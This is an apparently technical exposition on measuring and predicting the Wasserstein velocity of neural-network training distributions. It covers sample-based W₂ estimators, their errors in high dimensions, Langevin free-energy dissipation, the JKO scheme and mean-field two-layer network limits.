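The root mean square difference between outputs, introduced earlier, avoids these symmetries. For predictors f and g and chosen inputs z₁, …, z_m, it is given by

D(f, g)² = (1/m) Σ_i ‖f(z_i) − g(z_i)‖²

This is the Euclidean distance between the two predictors' output vectors, divided by √m, where an output vector lists a predictor's outputs on all m inputs. Every estimator for parameters therefore works for predictors too, with output vectors in place of parameter vectors. Output vectors can also be much shorter than parameter vectors. With a thousand inputs and ten outputs per input, an output vector has 10,000 entries, however large the network is.

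Let Φ(θ) be the output vector of the network with parameters θ, and suppose that for some constant K

‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖ ≤ K ‖θ − θ′‖

for all θ and θ′. Take an optimal coupling of the two parameter distributions and apply Φ to both members of each pair. The result is a coupling of the two predictor distributions, and its root mean square distance is at most K times the parameter W₂. Mattar and Sharon give this proof in an appendix. Dividing by the time step and taking the limit gives

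predictor velocity ≤ K × parameter velocity

For a predictor that multiplies its input by w, measured on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, K is √((1 + 4 + 9)/3), or about 2.16. In the example with loss (w − 3)² and a standard Gaussian start, the parameter velocity was √40, so the predictor velocity is about 13.7. The inequality holds with equality here because Φ stretches every displacement by the same factor.

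For most networks, no single K works for all parameter values. For example, the product ab changes at a rate of up to √(a² + b²) per unit of movement, and this rate grows without limit as a or b grows. A researcher can use the largest rate over a convex region, but has to check that all the runs stay inside it. Parameters can also move quickly while the predictor stays the same, so a low predictor velocity does not imply a low parameter velocity.

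The metric depends on which inputs the predictors are evaluated on and which form of their output is compared. The velocity on training inputs can therefore differ from the velocity on test inputs. A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities and shrinks Euclidean distances by a factor of at least two. It shrinks them far more once the probabilities are close to 0 and 1, so the velocity of the probabilities can fall almost to zero while the scores keep growing.

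*PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (Miyaguchi, 2019) lets the analyst treat predictors as points in a parameter space or in an infinite-dimensional function space. The analyst also chooses Σ(f), which determines the length √⟨v, Σ(f)⁻¹v⟩ of a small movement v at f. Directions outside the range of Σ(f) have infinite length. No direction has zero length, so moving the parameters along a symmetry still counts as movement unless the analyst works in function space. The paper defines the Wasserstein velocity as the root mean square length of the average velocity field. If that field circulates mass, the Wasserstein velocity is only an upper bound on the limit of W₂(q_t, q_{t+h})/h as h → 0.

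### Estimating W₂ between two snapshots

Suppose each snapshot holds n runs, and each run is a vector of d numbers. The table compares the main ways to estimate W₂. The third column shows what each would give with unlimited runs. The last column shows a stress test with n = 10 and d = 1,000,000. All runs in both snapshots are drawn independently from the same standard Gaussian, so the true distance is zero.

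| Estimator | Cost | With unlimited runs | Typical result when true W₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | nd | Lower bound | 447 |
| Gaussian formula, one variance per coordinate | nd | Lower bound | about 550 |
| Gaussian formula, full covariance | d³, or n²d if n < d | Lower bound | about 1,410 |
| Sliced distance times √d, with L directions | L × n(d + log n) | Lower bound | about 650 |
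| Exact assignment | n²d + n³ | Exact | about 1,410 |
| Debiased Sinkhorn | n²d, then n² per sweep | Depends on the regularisation | from 447 to about 1,410 |
| Pairing runs by seed | nd | Upper bound | 0, if both snapshots hold the same runs |

The distance between means is a lower bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance because the average of x − y under any coupling is the difference of the means, and its length is at most the root mean square of ‖x − y‖. This bound ignores every change of shape. The Gaussian formula adds the change in spread. It is also a lower bound, because the mean of ‖x − y‖² under a coupling depends only on the coupling's means and covariances, and every coupling has a Gaussian counterpart with the same means and covariances. Ignoring correlations by keeping only one variance per coordinate can lower this bound but cannot raise it.

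Exact assignment finds the one-to-one pairing of runs between the two samples that has the smallest mean squared distance. In one dimension, sorting both samples gives this pairing. In general, exact algorithms take about n³ operations, which is feasible for tens or hundreds of runs. Papp and Sherlock (2022) used exact solvers with up to 1,000 points in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*. With few runs of a large network, computing the n² distances takes most of the work.

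Sinkhorn's algorithm handles larger samples. It adds to the transport cost a penalty of ε times the KL divergence of the coupling from the independent one, then alternately rescales the rows and columns of an n × n matrix until both have the right sums. The penalty spreads the coupling out, so a distribution's cost to itself is positive. The debiased version corrects for this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself. When ε is very large, the coupling is almost independent and the debiased cost approaches the squared distance between the means. When ε is very small, it approaches the cost from exact assignment. Because the result depends on ε, a reported Sinkhorn distance is hard to interpret without it.

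The sliced distance projects both snapshots onto a random direction, solves the one-dimensional problem by sorting, averages the squared result over many directions, and takes the square root. It differs from W₂. If the whole distribution shifts by a vector a, its average squared projection is ‖a‖²/d, so in a million dimensions a shift of length 1 gives a sliced distance of 0.001. Multiplying the sliced distance by √d recovers W₂ for shifts and gives a lower bound on it for other changes. For a sliced distance that uses the displacement instead of its square, and for distributions inside a ball of radius R, Peyré bounds the sampling error by 2R/√n and the error from using L random directions by R/√L. About n/4 directions keep the second bound no larger than the first. Neither bound contains d, but multiplying the distance by √d also multiplies its error by √d.

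The simplest method is to pair the snapshots by seed. Each run i has a displacement vector δ_i between the two snapshots, and the estimate is the root mean square of the lengths of these vectors. This method needs no transport solver, and its sampling error is small because it averages over independent runs. However, it estimates an upper bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which can be loose. In the related problem of Markov chain convergence, Papp and Sherlock found that even the best available couplings sometimes gave very loose bounds. Their sample-based bounds improved estimates of the time to convergence by up to a factor of ten.

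The same displacements also give the lower bound, because the length of their average is the distance between the sample means. Sampling noise makes the square of this length overestimate, on average, the squared distance between the true means. Averaging the inner products ⟨δ_i, δ_j⟩ over all pairs of different runs removes this bias. For the loss (w − 3)² with a standard Gaussian start, the lower bound on the initial velocity is 6 and the upper bound is about 6.3, which is close enough that there is little reason to compute anything else.

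Measuring W₂ between two snapshots of a single wide network's neurons involves no sampling error. The n neurons are the entire distribution, so solving the assignment problem exactly gives the exact distance. Sampling error arises only if one treats the neurons as a sample from an infinitely wide network.

### Why few runs in many dimensions look far apart

The numbers in the last column of the table are large because two independent draws from the same high-dimensional distribution can be far apart. Let x and y be independent draws from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Each coordinate of x − y has variance 2, so the mean of ‖x − y‖² is 2d. For d = 1,000,000, the distance is about √2,000,000, or 1,414. Papp and Sherlock make the same point for any distribution: with one draw from each of two equal distributions, the estimated squared distance is on average twice the variance summed over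 coordinates.

Using ten runs per snapshot hardly improves the estimate. The distance between two independent draws varies by only about 1 around 1,414, so all 100 distances between the two snapshots are nearly equal, and the best pairing is barely better than a random one. Repeating the experiment gives almost the same wrong value, so an error bar that reflects only the variation between repetitions would be tiny.

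Dividing the distance between the two samples by a time step of 0.01 magnifies the error, giving an estimated velocity of about 141,000 for a distribution that is not moving. A more realistic initialisation has a standard deviation of 0.02 per parameter, which reduces the spurious distance to 28. That is still far more than the true distance of 1 in the earlier example, where the standard deviation of a million parameters grew from 0.020 to 0.021.

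The obvious precaution is to use the same seeds in both snapshots. Exact assignment then gives an estimate no larger than the one from pairing by seed, because the seed pairing is one of the possible assignments. The square of this estimate is still too high on average, because W₂² is a convex function of the two distributions and the sampled distributions equal the true ones only on average. The expected squared displacement under seed pairing is therefore also an upper bound on the true W₂².

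For short steps, though, exact assignment gives the same result as pairing runs by seed. If every run moves less than half the distance between the two closest runs, each run's starting point is closer to its own end point than to any other. With any fixed number of runs, shrinking the time step therefore gives the speed of the runs, which may be greater than the Wasserstein velocity. For the Gaussian that rotates in the plane at angular speed ω, the estimate approaches about 1.4ω, although the true velocity is zero. To detect the cancellation, an experimenter needs runs so dense that some of them reach their neighbours' old positions within one step. In a million dimensions, with neighbours 1,414 apart, no realistic number of runs is dense enough.

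### Choosing the time step and checking the result

A long step averages over changes in velocity. In the example with loss (w − 3)², the true initial velocity is 6.32. A step of 0.5 gives an estimate of 4.00, a step of 0.1 gives 5.73, and a step of 0.01 gives 6.26. When the distributions are known exactly, a shorter step always gives a more accurate estimate in this example.

When the distributions are estimated, too short a step h makes the velocity inaccurate. Suppose each snapshot's estimate is within a distance e of the true distribution and the velocity changes at a rate of at most about A. The error in the velocity is then up to 2e/h from the estimates plus about Ah/2 from the finite step. The sum is smallest at h = 2√(e/A), where it equals 2√(eA). With e = 0.01 and A = 1, the best step is 0.2 and the error can still reach 0.2. Reducing e by a factor of 100 reduces this minimum bound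 only by a factor of 10. Tracking the same runs across snapshots avoids much of this trade-off, because the error in a displacement shrinks with the displacement. The exception is training with strong batch noise, where the apparent speed keeps rising as the step gets shorter.

The most useful check is a control that compares two samples from the same time. Papp and Sherlock turn it into a correction. Let X and Z be independent samples from the earlier distribution and Y a sample from the later one, all with n runs, and define

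U = W₂(Y, Z)² − W₂(X, Z)²

The second term is the estimate obtained when the distribution has not changed. U is correct on average if the two distributions are equal or differ only by a shift. If the distribution spreads, so that the optimal map from the later distribution to the earlier one never moves two points further apart, U is too high on average. For Gaussians, this condition means that the variance did not fall in any direction. U is too low on average if the optimal map from the earlier distribution to the later one has the same property, as it does when the distribution narrows under the loss (w − 3)². Papp and Sherlock call the condition strong and expect that researchers usually cannot verify it. In their example, a Gaussian widens in one direction and narrows in another. Its variances change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 1/4, and the true squared distance is 0.42. With one run per sample,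 U averages 0.25, or −0.25 if the second term is computed from the later distribution instead.

The unsquared difference W₂(Y, Z) − W₂(X, Z) needs no such condition. On average, it is never larger than the true distance, but it can be much smaller. In tests on Gaussians that differed only in spread, with 1,000 samples each, the squared version of this lower bound had relative errors of 14% to 69% in 10 dimensions and 37% to 71% in 100.

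The correction removes bias but not noise. In the million-dimensional example with one run per sample, U varies by about 3,500, so a shift must have a length of about 59 to stand out. However, X and Y only have to be independent of Z, not of each other. If they are the same run at two times, the noise for a shift of length a falls to 2.8a, and a shift of about 3 is enough. Papp and Sherlock also give an algorithm that estimates this noise by leaving out each run in turn, which takes computation of the same order as solving the assignment problem once.

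Two checks that take less computation are halving the time step and doubling the number of runs. If the velocity doubles when the time step is halved, the estimated distance is mostly sampling error. If the velocity instead rises by a factor of √2, random motion is the likely cause.

### How the error falls with the number of runs

For distributions on a bounded region in d dimensions, Peyré gives the rate at which the worst-case error in W₂ falls with the number of runs, n. The rate is n^(−1/4) for d < 4, n^(−1/4) with an extra logarithmic factor for d = 4, and n^(−1/d) for d > 4. At the n^(−1/d) rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many runs in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as many in 100 dimensions.

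The rate n^(−1/d) comes from the spacing between runs. If n runs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube of side 1, each gets a box with sides of n^(−1/d). We cannot tell from the sample how the mass is arranged inside a box, and correcting a mistake means moving mass about one box width. For the version of the distance that uses displacement rather than squared displacement, Peyré proves that no estimator has a better worst-case rate in three or more dimensions, even if the density is known to lie between ½ and 3/2 everywhere.

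If all the runs lie on a smooth surface of dimension d′, then d′ replaces d in the rate. Trained networks may therefore be easier to measure than their parameter count suggests, but someone has to show that the surface exists and has a low dimension. The rate also improves if the densities are smooth and the researcher blurs the samples before comparing them. For a density with one square-integrable derivative, the rate for the plain displacement becomes n^(−2/(d+2)), which in 10 dimensions is an improvement from n^(−1/10) to n^(−1/6).

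With n samples and a fixed regularisation strength ε, Sinkhorn's algorithm estimates a regularised transport cost with an error of order n^(−1/2). Recovering the exact transport cost requires a smaller ε, which increases the sampling error. Peyré balances the sampling error against the regularisation error using a deliberately conservative bound, which in 10 dimensions falls only as n^(−1/32).

A velocity measurement compares neighbouring snapshots, whose distributions are nearly equal, and this is a hard case for all these methods. Under some regularity conditions, the random variation of the estimated transport cost falls like n^(−1/2) when the two distributions are well separated. That leading term vanishes when they are equal, leaving only the cost of matching one random sample to another.

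It seems that smoothness in time should help, since snapshots from nearby times carry information about one another. Kim (2026), in *A Temporal-Spatial Minimax Rate for Smoothly-Varying Distributions in Wasserstein Space*, works out how much. The task is to forecast a moving distribution from M samples in total, spread over equally spaced past snapshots. The assumption is a limit on the k-th derivative of the velocity field, so k = 0 limits the speed and k = 1 the acceleration. When the snapshots are dense in time and the forecast horizon is short, Kim proves that in three or more dimensions the worst-case error of any method falls no faster than

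M^(−(k+1)/(d(k+1)+1))

The proof uses a distribution that stays fixed until shortly before the last snapshot and then moves somewhere new. If the move starts earlier, more samples come from after it began, but the distribution may also have moved further, and the worst case balances these two effects.

For k = 0 the rate is M^(−1/(d+1)), and Kim shows that pooling all the samples from a recent window of well-chosen length attains it. For k ≥ 1 a matching method exists only if two further estimates hold, and nobody has proved them in general. As k grows, the rate approaches M^(−1/d), the rate for a distribution that does not move.

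| Dimension | k = 0 | k = 1 | Not moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | M^(−0.250) | M^(−0.286) | M^(−0.333) |
| 10 | M^(−0.091) | M^(−0.095) | M^(−0.100) |
| 100 | M^(−0.0099) | M^(−0.00995) | M^(−0.0100) |

In three dimensions, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples if the only assumption is a limit on how fast the distribution changes, and 8 times as many if the distribution doesn't change. In 100 dimensions, smoothness makes almost no difference because the shape of the distribution is so hard to learn. If the snapshots are too far apart in time, the error depends on their spacing and the number of runs per snapshot, regardless of the total number of samples.

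Kim's theorem concerns error in the distribution's position, and dividing by the step turns this into a larger error in velocity. The theorem is also a worst-case result for samples drawn separately at each time. An experimenter who follows the same runs has more information, because they know where each run went. If the distribution only shifts and keeps a known Gaussian shape, the theorem gives a rate of M^(−(k+1)/(2k+3)) in any dimension, or M^(−2/5) for k = 1. The movement of the mean is far easier to measure than the change in shape.

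### A multiscale analysis of a network on MNIST

Mattar and Sharon measure how close a whole sequence of distributions comes to a shortest path, not just the velocity at a single time. They delete every second distribution and predict it as the midpoint of the displacement interpolation between its neighbours. They call the W₂ distance between the prediction and the deleted distribution a detail. They then repeat this on the remaining sequence, at twice the spacing. The optimality number ω is the sum of the details over all scales.

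A sequence that moves along a geodesic at constant speed has ω = 0. The converse fails because the procedure never tests the distributions that remain at the coarsest level, so a path that is straight and at constant speed between them but changes direction at each one also has ω = 0. A straight path at varying speed has ω > 0. Under the loss (w − 3)², for instance, the Gaussian moves in a straight line but slows down, and snapshots at times 0, 0.5 and 1 give a detail of 0.63. A high ω during training may therefore mean only that training slowed down.

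Mattar and Sharon's example of particles in an electric field needs the same care. They calculate ω = 0.32 for ten particles that follow the field between two charges, and 4.67 after adding noise. A cloud that follows a vector field doesn't generally trace a geodesic, and in this example the field lines are curved and the particles change speed along them. Mattar and Sharon treat any such path as a geodesic, so they expect ω to be zero without noise and attribute the difference to numerical error and the finite time step.

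Mattar and Sharon trained a small convolutional neural network with 2,346 weights on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They made 161 passes over the data at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁵, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size of each parameter. After each pass, they averaged the network's output probabilities over all the images of a given digit. For the digit 3, this gives a sequence of 161 probability distributions over the labels 0 to 9, which are roughly uniform at first and concentrated on 3 by the end. Over four levels, ω is 8.788, which they consider informative mainly in comparison with other optimisers, learning rates or networks.

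The largest detail decreases from coarse to fine scales. They conclude from this that the weights "follow a smooth path in a 2346-dimensional space", but the data cannot support that conclusion.

The experiment used one network, and its distributions are that network's average answers to one kind of image, not distributions over weights or predictors. Many different weight vectors give the same average answer. The Lipschitz inequality limits how fast the outputs can change when the weights change slowly, but it doesn't limit how fast the weights can change when the outputs change slowly. For example, the network could reorder all its hidden units between two snapshots and ω would stay the same.

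The conclusion also needs the converse of the theorem behind it. Mattar and Sharon prove that if the Wasserstein velocity of a curve is at most Γ, then the details at level ℓ are at most Γ·2^(1−ℓ), so the bound halves at each finer level. They do not prove that shrinking details imply a finite velocity. A finite sequence of distributions could not show that the velocity is finite anyway, since we can join any 161 distributions into a curve of finite velocity by displacement interpolation.

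The theorem's assumption almost certainly fails for this experiment. The labels stay at the positions 0 to 9 and only their probabilities change, so the Wasserstein velocity is infinite, as in the earlier two-point example. A curve of infinite velocity like this one would still produce details that shrink towards finer scales. Suppose a small probability δ passes from one label to the next over two time steps. Halfway through, the displacement interpolation predicts a mass δ at the midpoint between the labels, but half of δ is still at the first label and half has reached the second. Correcting the prediction moves a mass δ by a distance of ½, so the detail is ½√δ. When the time step halves, δ halves and the detail shrinks by a factor of √2. The number of details doubles at each finer scale, so saving snapshots more often would increase ω without limit.

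Another difficulty is that ω depends on the labels' positions on the number line. The penalty per unit of mass is 25 for mistaking a 3 for an 8 and 1 for mistaking it for a 2, although a 3 looks more like an 8. Renumbering the classes would therefore change ω without changing the network.

The sequence does show how the average answer for a 3 settled on the right label, with most of the change visible at coarse scales. Mattar and Sharon also report irregular details at fine scales, which they attribute to the randomness of the optimiser. Studying the path of the weights would require saving the weights themselves. All 161 snapshots hold about 378,000 numbers, which fit in a 1.5-megabyte file. With a single run, a detail is then the distance from one weight vector to the midpoint of its neighbours. Repeating the run with other seeds would give samples of q_t, and with them the upper and lower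 bounds on its velocity.

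## Predicting the velocity from the training rule

If we know the parameters' update rule, we can compute the Wasserstein velocity without comparing samples of runs. For gradient descent on the full data with a small learning rate, the velocity field is −∇L. Gradient noise adds a term that depends on the distribution over parameters.

### Gradient descent with Gaussian noise

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise in every step:

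θ_{k+1} = θ_k − h∇L(θ_k) + √(2Dh) ξ_k

Here h is the step size, ξ_k is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussians, and D is called the temperature. To model batch noise this way, suppose the error in a batch gradient has variance c in each coordinate. A step with learning rate η then adds noise of variance η²c. Setting this equal to 2Dη gives D = ηc/2, so halving the learning rate halves the temperature.

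To find the velocity field, take a smooth function φ that is zero outside a bounded region and expand its average over one step δ:

E[φ(θ + δ)] − E[φ(θ)] ≈ E[∇φ·δ] + ½ E[δᵀ(∇²φ)δ]

The noise has mean zero, so the first term is −h E[∇φ·∇L]. In the second term the noise contributes hD E[∇·∇φ], and everything else shrinks faster than h. Integration by parts turns E[∇·∇φ] into −E[∇φ·∇log q]. Dividing by h and letting h shrink gives

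d/dt E[φ] = E[∇φ·(−∇L − D∇log q)]

This is the averaged form of the continuity equation, so the velocity field is v = −∇(L + D log q). Substituting v into the continuity equation gives the earlier Fokker–Planck equation. Because v is a gradient, its norm is the Wasserstein velocity s(t).

### Free energy and the dissipation identity

The free energy of a distribution q is

F(q) = E[L] + D E[log q]

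The second term is −D times the entropy, so it is lower for more spread-out distributions. If we move a little mass to the point θ, F changes in proportion to L(θ) + D log q(θ), up to an additive constant. This function is the first variation of F, and v is minus its gradient.

Now let the mass move along any field u. The chain rule gives dF/dt = −E[v·u], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality F falls at a rate of at most ‖v‖‖u‖. Among fields of a given norm, the one that points along v therefore lowers F fastest. Langevin dynamics has u = v, so

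dF/dt = −E[‖v‖²] = −s(t)²

The squared Wasserstein velocity equals the rate at which free energy falls. Integrating over time, the action equals the total drop in free energy.

When D = 0, the free energy is the average loss, so the velocity can be calculated from the loss curve alone. In the earlier noiseless example with loss (w − 3)², the average loss was 10e^{−4t}. It falls at an initial rate of 40, so the initial velocity is √40, as before. This calculation doesn't require a transport solver, however many parameters the model has, but it requires the training loss averaged over seeds and a learning rate small enough for the continuous description to hold.

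When D > 0, let q_∞ be the limiting density from earlier, proportional to e^{−L/D}. Substituting log q_∞ into the definition of F gives

F(q) − F(q_∞) = D × KL(q‖q_∞)

The KL divergence from the final distribution falls at rate s²/D. A point mass has infinite free energy at any positive temperature, so noisy training from a fixed start has infinite action.

The identity can also be used to define a gradient flow. Let g(q) be the slope of F, the fastest rate at which F can fall per unit of W₂ distance, which here is ‖v‖. Along any curve, F falls at a rate of at most s·g, which is at most ½s² + ½g². *The Bayesian update* (2017) defines a gradient flow as a curve along which F falls at exactly ½s² + ½g². This definition works in any metric space.

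### The quadratic loss in full

Take the loss (w − 3)² again, now at temperature D, with w starting from a Gaussian with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The velocity field is linear in w, so the distribution stays Gaussian, and

m(t) = 3 + (m₀ − 3)e^{−2t}

σ(t)² = D/2 + (σ₀² − D/2)e^{−4t}

Differentiating gives dm/dt = −2(m − 3) and dσ/dt = D/σ − 2σ. The squared velocity is the sum of their squares:

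s² = 4(m − 3)² + (D/σ − 2σ)²

The free energy of the Gaussian is

F = (m − 3)² + σ² − D log σ − (D/2) log(2πe)

Its time derivative is 2(m − 3)·dm/dt + (2σ − D/σ)·dσ/dt. The factors in front are −dm/dt and −dσ/dt, so dF/dt = −s².

The table uses m₀ = 0, σ₀ = 1 and D = 0.5.

| t | Mean | Standard deviation | s | s² | F − F(q_∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.185 | 38.25 | 9.403 |
| 0.25 | 1.180 | 0.725 | 3.718 | 13.82 | 3.401 |
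| 0.5 | 1.896 | 0.593 | 2.234 | 4.989 | 1.234 |
| 1 | 2.594 | 0.514 | 0.814 | 0.662 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.945 | 0.500 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

As a numerical check, F falls by 0.0998 between t = 0.49 and t = 0.51, a rate of 4.99, which matches s² at t = 0.5.

With noise, the loss curve no longer gives the velocity. At t = 0 the squared velocity is 38.25, but the average loss falls at a rate of 39 because the distribution is also losing entropy. The mismatch is much larger if the runs start at the minimum, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1. Noise then spreads them out, and the average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.25 while free energy falls throughout. The initial velocity in this case is 0.5/0.1 − 0.2 = 4.8.

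### The Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto scheme

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, were the first to show that the Fokker–Planck equation is steepest descent of free energy in W₂. As far as they knew, W₂ did not come from a Riemannian metric, so they could not simply write down a gradient. They worked in discrete time instead. From the current distribution q_k, each step of length τ picks the q that minimises

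W₂(q_k, q)²/(2τ) + F(q)

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes this as lowering F as fast as possible without changing the distribution too much. For a point mass at zero temperature, it reduces to gradient descent with the gradient evaluated at the end of the step instead of the start.

In the quadratic example we can do a step by hand. Among distributions with a given mean and standard deviation, a Gaussian has the lowest free energy and the smallest W₂ distance from the current Gaussian, so the minimiser is Gaussian. Its mean m′ and standard deviation σ′ minimise

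[(m′ − m)² + (σ′ − σ)²]/(2τ) + (m′ − 3)² + σ′² − D log σ′

With τ = 0.1 and the starting values from the table, the step ends at mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.881. The exact values at t = 0.1 are 0.544 and 0.868.

Jordan and colleagues proved that each step has exactly one minimiser and that, as τ shrinks, the density converges weakly to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation at every time. The loss must be smooth and non-negative, with ‖∇L‖ ≤ C(L + 1) for some constant C. For example, (w − 3)² satisfies this bound with C = 1, but e^{w²} violates it. The starting density must have a finite second moment and finite free energy. The theorem doesn't require a final density q_∞ to exist, so it also covers pure diffusion, where L is constant.

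The velocity depends on ∇log q, which weak convergence does not control. *Geodesically Semiconvex Approximations in the Wasserstein Space and Applications to Flow Interchange* (2026) gives a stronger result on a bounded region. If the loss is twice differentiable and the starting density is sufficiently regular and lies between two positive constants, the density and its first two derivatives converge in mean square over space and time.

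The scheme also gives a discrete version of the dissipation identity, with a weaker constant. Since q_k is itself a candidate in the minimisation, the minimiser q_{k+1} satisfies W₂²/(2τ) ≤ F(q_k) − F(q_{k+1}). Dividing by τ shows that the squared average velocity over a step is at most twice the rate at which F falls. In the hand-computed step, the squared velocity is 26.4 and the rate is 29.1, so the inequality holds there even without the factor of two. *Nonlinear kinetic Fokker-Planck equations as gradient flows of the free energy* (2026) uses De Giorgi's interpolation, a standard way to sharpen such estimates, which solves the same minimisation for every step length between 0 and τ.

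Pure diffusion is also steepest descent of ½∫‖∇q‖² when we measure movement by the mean square difference between densities instead of the 2-Wasserstein distance. But once the loss varies, the Fokker–Planck equation has no gradient-flow structure for that mean square distance, according to *Strong L² H² convergence of the JKO scheme for the Fokker-Planck equation* (2022). Each step of the JKO scheme requires solving a transport problem, and *Discretizing the Fokker-Planck equation with second-order accuracy* (2024) notes that practitioners often use a backward Euler method instead because it needs less computation.

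### Neurons in a wide two-layer network

So far q_t has described many runs that do not affect one another. The neurons in a single network do affect one another, because the loss depends on their combined output. Write x for the weights of one neuron and φ(x, z) for its output on input z. The network's output G(z) is the average of φ(x, z) over the distribution q of neurons, and with N training examples the loss is

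F(q) = (1/N) Σ_k (G(z_k) − y_k)²

Writing r_k for the error G(z_k) − y_k, the first variation at x is (2/N) Σ_k r_k φ(x, z_k). A neuron at x therefore moves with velocity

v(x) = −(2/N) Σ_k r_k ∇_x φ(x, z_k)

Neurons influence one another only through the errors r_k, which are the same for all neurons. There is no log q term because there is no noise.

This velocity is n times what ordinary gradient descent gives, because each of the n neurons contributes only 1/n of the output. So k ordinary steps with learning rate η correspond to a flow time of kη/n.

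Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that in continuous time the loss falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons. This dissipation identity holds for networks of any width.

The simplest case shows how neurons in one network differ from independent training runs. Let each neuron be a single number x, let the network output their average m, and let the loss be (m − 3)². Every neuron moves at −2(m − 3), so the distribution shifts without narrowing. If it starts as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its initial velocity is 6. For independent runs, each with loss (x − 3)², the initial velocity would be √40. The neurons end with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but any distribution with mean 3 has zero loss.

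If neurons have an inner weight u and an outer weight v but no nonlinearity, a Gaussian distribution of neurons centred at zero stays Gaussian. Peyré derives the equation for its covariance matrix. With one training example, input 1 and output 1, the network's output is the covariance c of u and v. The squared velocity is then

s² = 4(c − 1)² (Var u + Var v)

If u and v start independent with variance 1, s is √8, or about 2.8. Doubling both starting standard deviations doubles the velocity without changing the initial predictor.

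### The infinite-width limit

Chizat and Bach proved that if the starting distribution of n neurons converges in W₂ to some q_0 as n grows, then the distribution at each later time converges to the unique Wasserstein gradient flow of F from q_0. Drawing the starting neurons independently from q_0 satisfies this condition.

Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen proved a version for stochastic gradient descent in 2018, with an explicit error. Nguyen, in *On the Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Neural Networks*, an exposition of their proof by another author, gives the bound for n neurons, step size ε and training time T. Apart from logarithmic factors and the number of weights per neuron, it is

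C e^{CT} √max(1/n, ε)

Using a hundred times as many neurons and a step size a hundred times smaller reduces the bound about tenfold. The constant C depends on bounds for the activation function, the data and the gradients. The factor e^{CT} can make the bound useless for long training. The theorem assumes that each step uses a fresh example. Batch noise then averages out as the step size shrinks, so the limit has no noise and does not vary between seeds.

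Chizat and Bach's main theorem concerns where the flow ends. A flow can stop, with zero Wasserstein velocity, at a distribution that does not minimise the loss, because its velocity is zero whenever the gradient of the first variation is zero at the neurons. With a convex loss, a global minimum also requires the first variation itself to be zero at the neurons and non-negative everywhere else. For example, if every neuron has zero inner and outer weights and the activation function is smooth and equals zero at zero, as tanh does, the network does not move, whatever its loss.

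They proved that the limit of the flow is a global minimiser under the following conditions:

- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output.
- Scaling a neuron's weights scales its output in a fixed way. Either its output is proportional to the outer weight and otherwise bounded, as with sigmoid neurons, or multiplying all its weights by λ multiplies its output by λ², as with ReLU neurons.
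- The starting neurons cover enough of the space. For ReLU-type networks, a sphere around the origin is enough. No finite set of neurons can meet this condition.
- The functions involved satisfy a technical regularity condition, which is hard to check but fails only in contrived cases.
- The flow converges in W₂. Chizat and Bach assume this and could not prove it under interesting conditions.

If the limit were not optimal, the first variation would be negative in some direction. Some neurons would already point in that direction, and the scaling property would make them grow and move the flow away from the limit. Ordinary ReLU networks fall outside the theorem because the gradient is discontinuous at the kink, so Chizat and Bach prove their ReLU result for a smoother parameterisation. Peyré cites later work that handles the kink.

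The theorem gives neither a rate of convergence nor a sufficient width. In an experiment with labels from a ReLU network of 4 neurons, Chizat and Bach found that training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100. The inputs were low-dimensional and the labels came from a network of the same kind, so the experiment gives little evidence about the width needed for real data.

### How slowly the loss can fall

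Na and Yang (2026) show in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* that this flow can be extremely slow even when the target function is smooth. They first use the dissipation identity to bound how far the neurons can travel.

Let R be half the mean squared error and R₀ its starting value. The action up to time t equals the drop in R, so it is at most R₀. Since length² is at most duration × action, the distribution of neurons moves a W₂ distance of at most √(R₀t). Let M_t be the mean squared length of the neurons' weight vectors at time t. Its square root is the W₂ distance from a point mass at zero, and the triangle inequality gives √M_t ≤ √M_0 + √(R₀t). Squaring gives the lemma that Na and Yang use:

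M_t ≤ 2(M_0 + R₀t)

The weights limit which functions the network can represent. Na and Yang measure a function's size by its Barron norm, roughly the smallest average product of outer and inner weights that can produce it. By the lemma, this norm grows at most linearly with time. They then prove that some functions with r continuous derivatives in d > 2r dimensions are hard to approximate with a small norm. With norm κ, the error cannot in general fall faster than κ^{−2r/(d−2r)}. The mean squared error of the flow therefore cannot fall faster than

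t^{−4r/(d−2r)}

For functions with two continuous derivatives, reducing the error tenfold at this rate takes about 5.6 times as long in 10 dimensions, 100 times as long in 20 dimensions and 10¹² times as long in 100 dimensions. The result holds for any width and any number of training examples, because neither appears in the lemma.

The result is worst-case, and nobody has given an explicit example of such a target function. The error can also fall below the rate for long periods, as long as it keeps returning above any faster rate. Na and Yang assume inputs distributed uniformly over a cube, squared error and a Lipschitz activation function, and they leave open the cases of cross-entropy loss and accelerated training.

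### Training the outer weights much faster

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025) obtain a positive result with rates in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*. In their setting, the outer weights adapt so quickly that they are always optimal for the current inner weights, so we only need to track the distribution of inner weights, which has density q. The labels come from a "teacher" network whose inner weights have density p.

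As the penalty on the outer weights goes to zero, the quantity that training minimises becomes ∫ p²/q, up to a constant factor. Its first variation is −(p/q)², so the velocity field is

v = ∇(p/q)²

Neurons move towards places where the teacher has many neurons and the student has few. Where the student's density q is a tenth of the teacher's density p, (p/q)² is 100, which explains the resulting equation's name, "ultra-fast diffusion". Barboni and colleagues show that q converges to p exponentially without the penalty and at a power-law rate with a fixed penalty.

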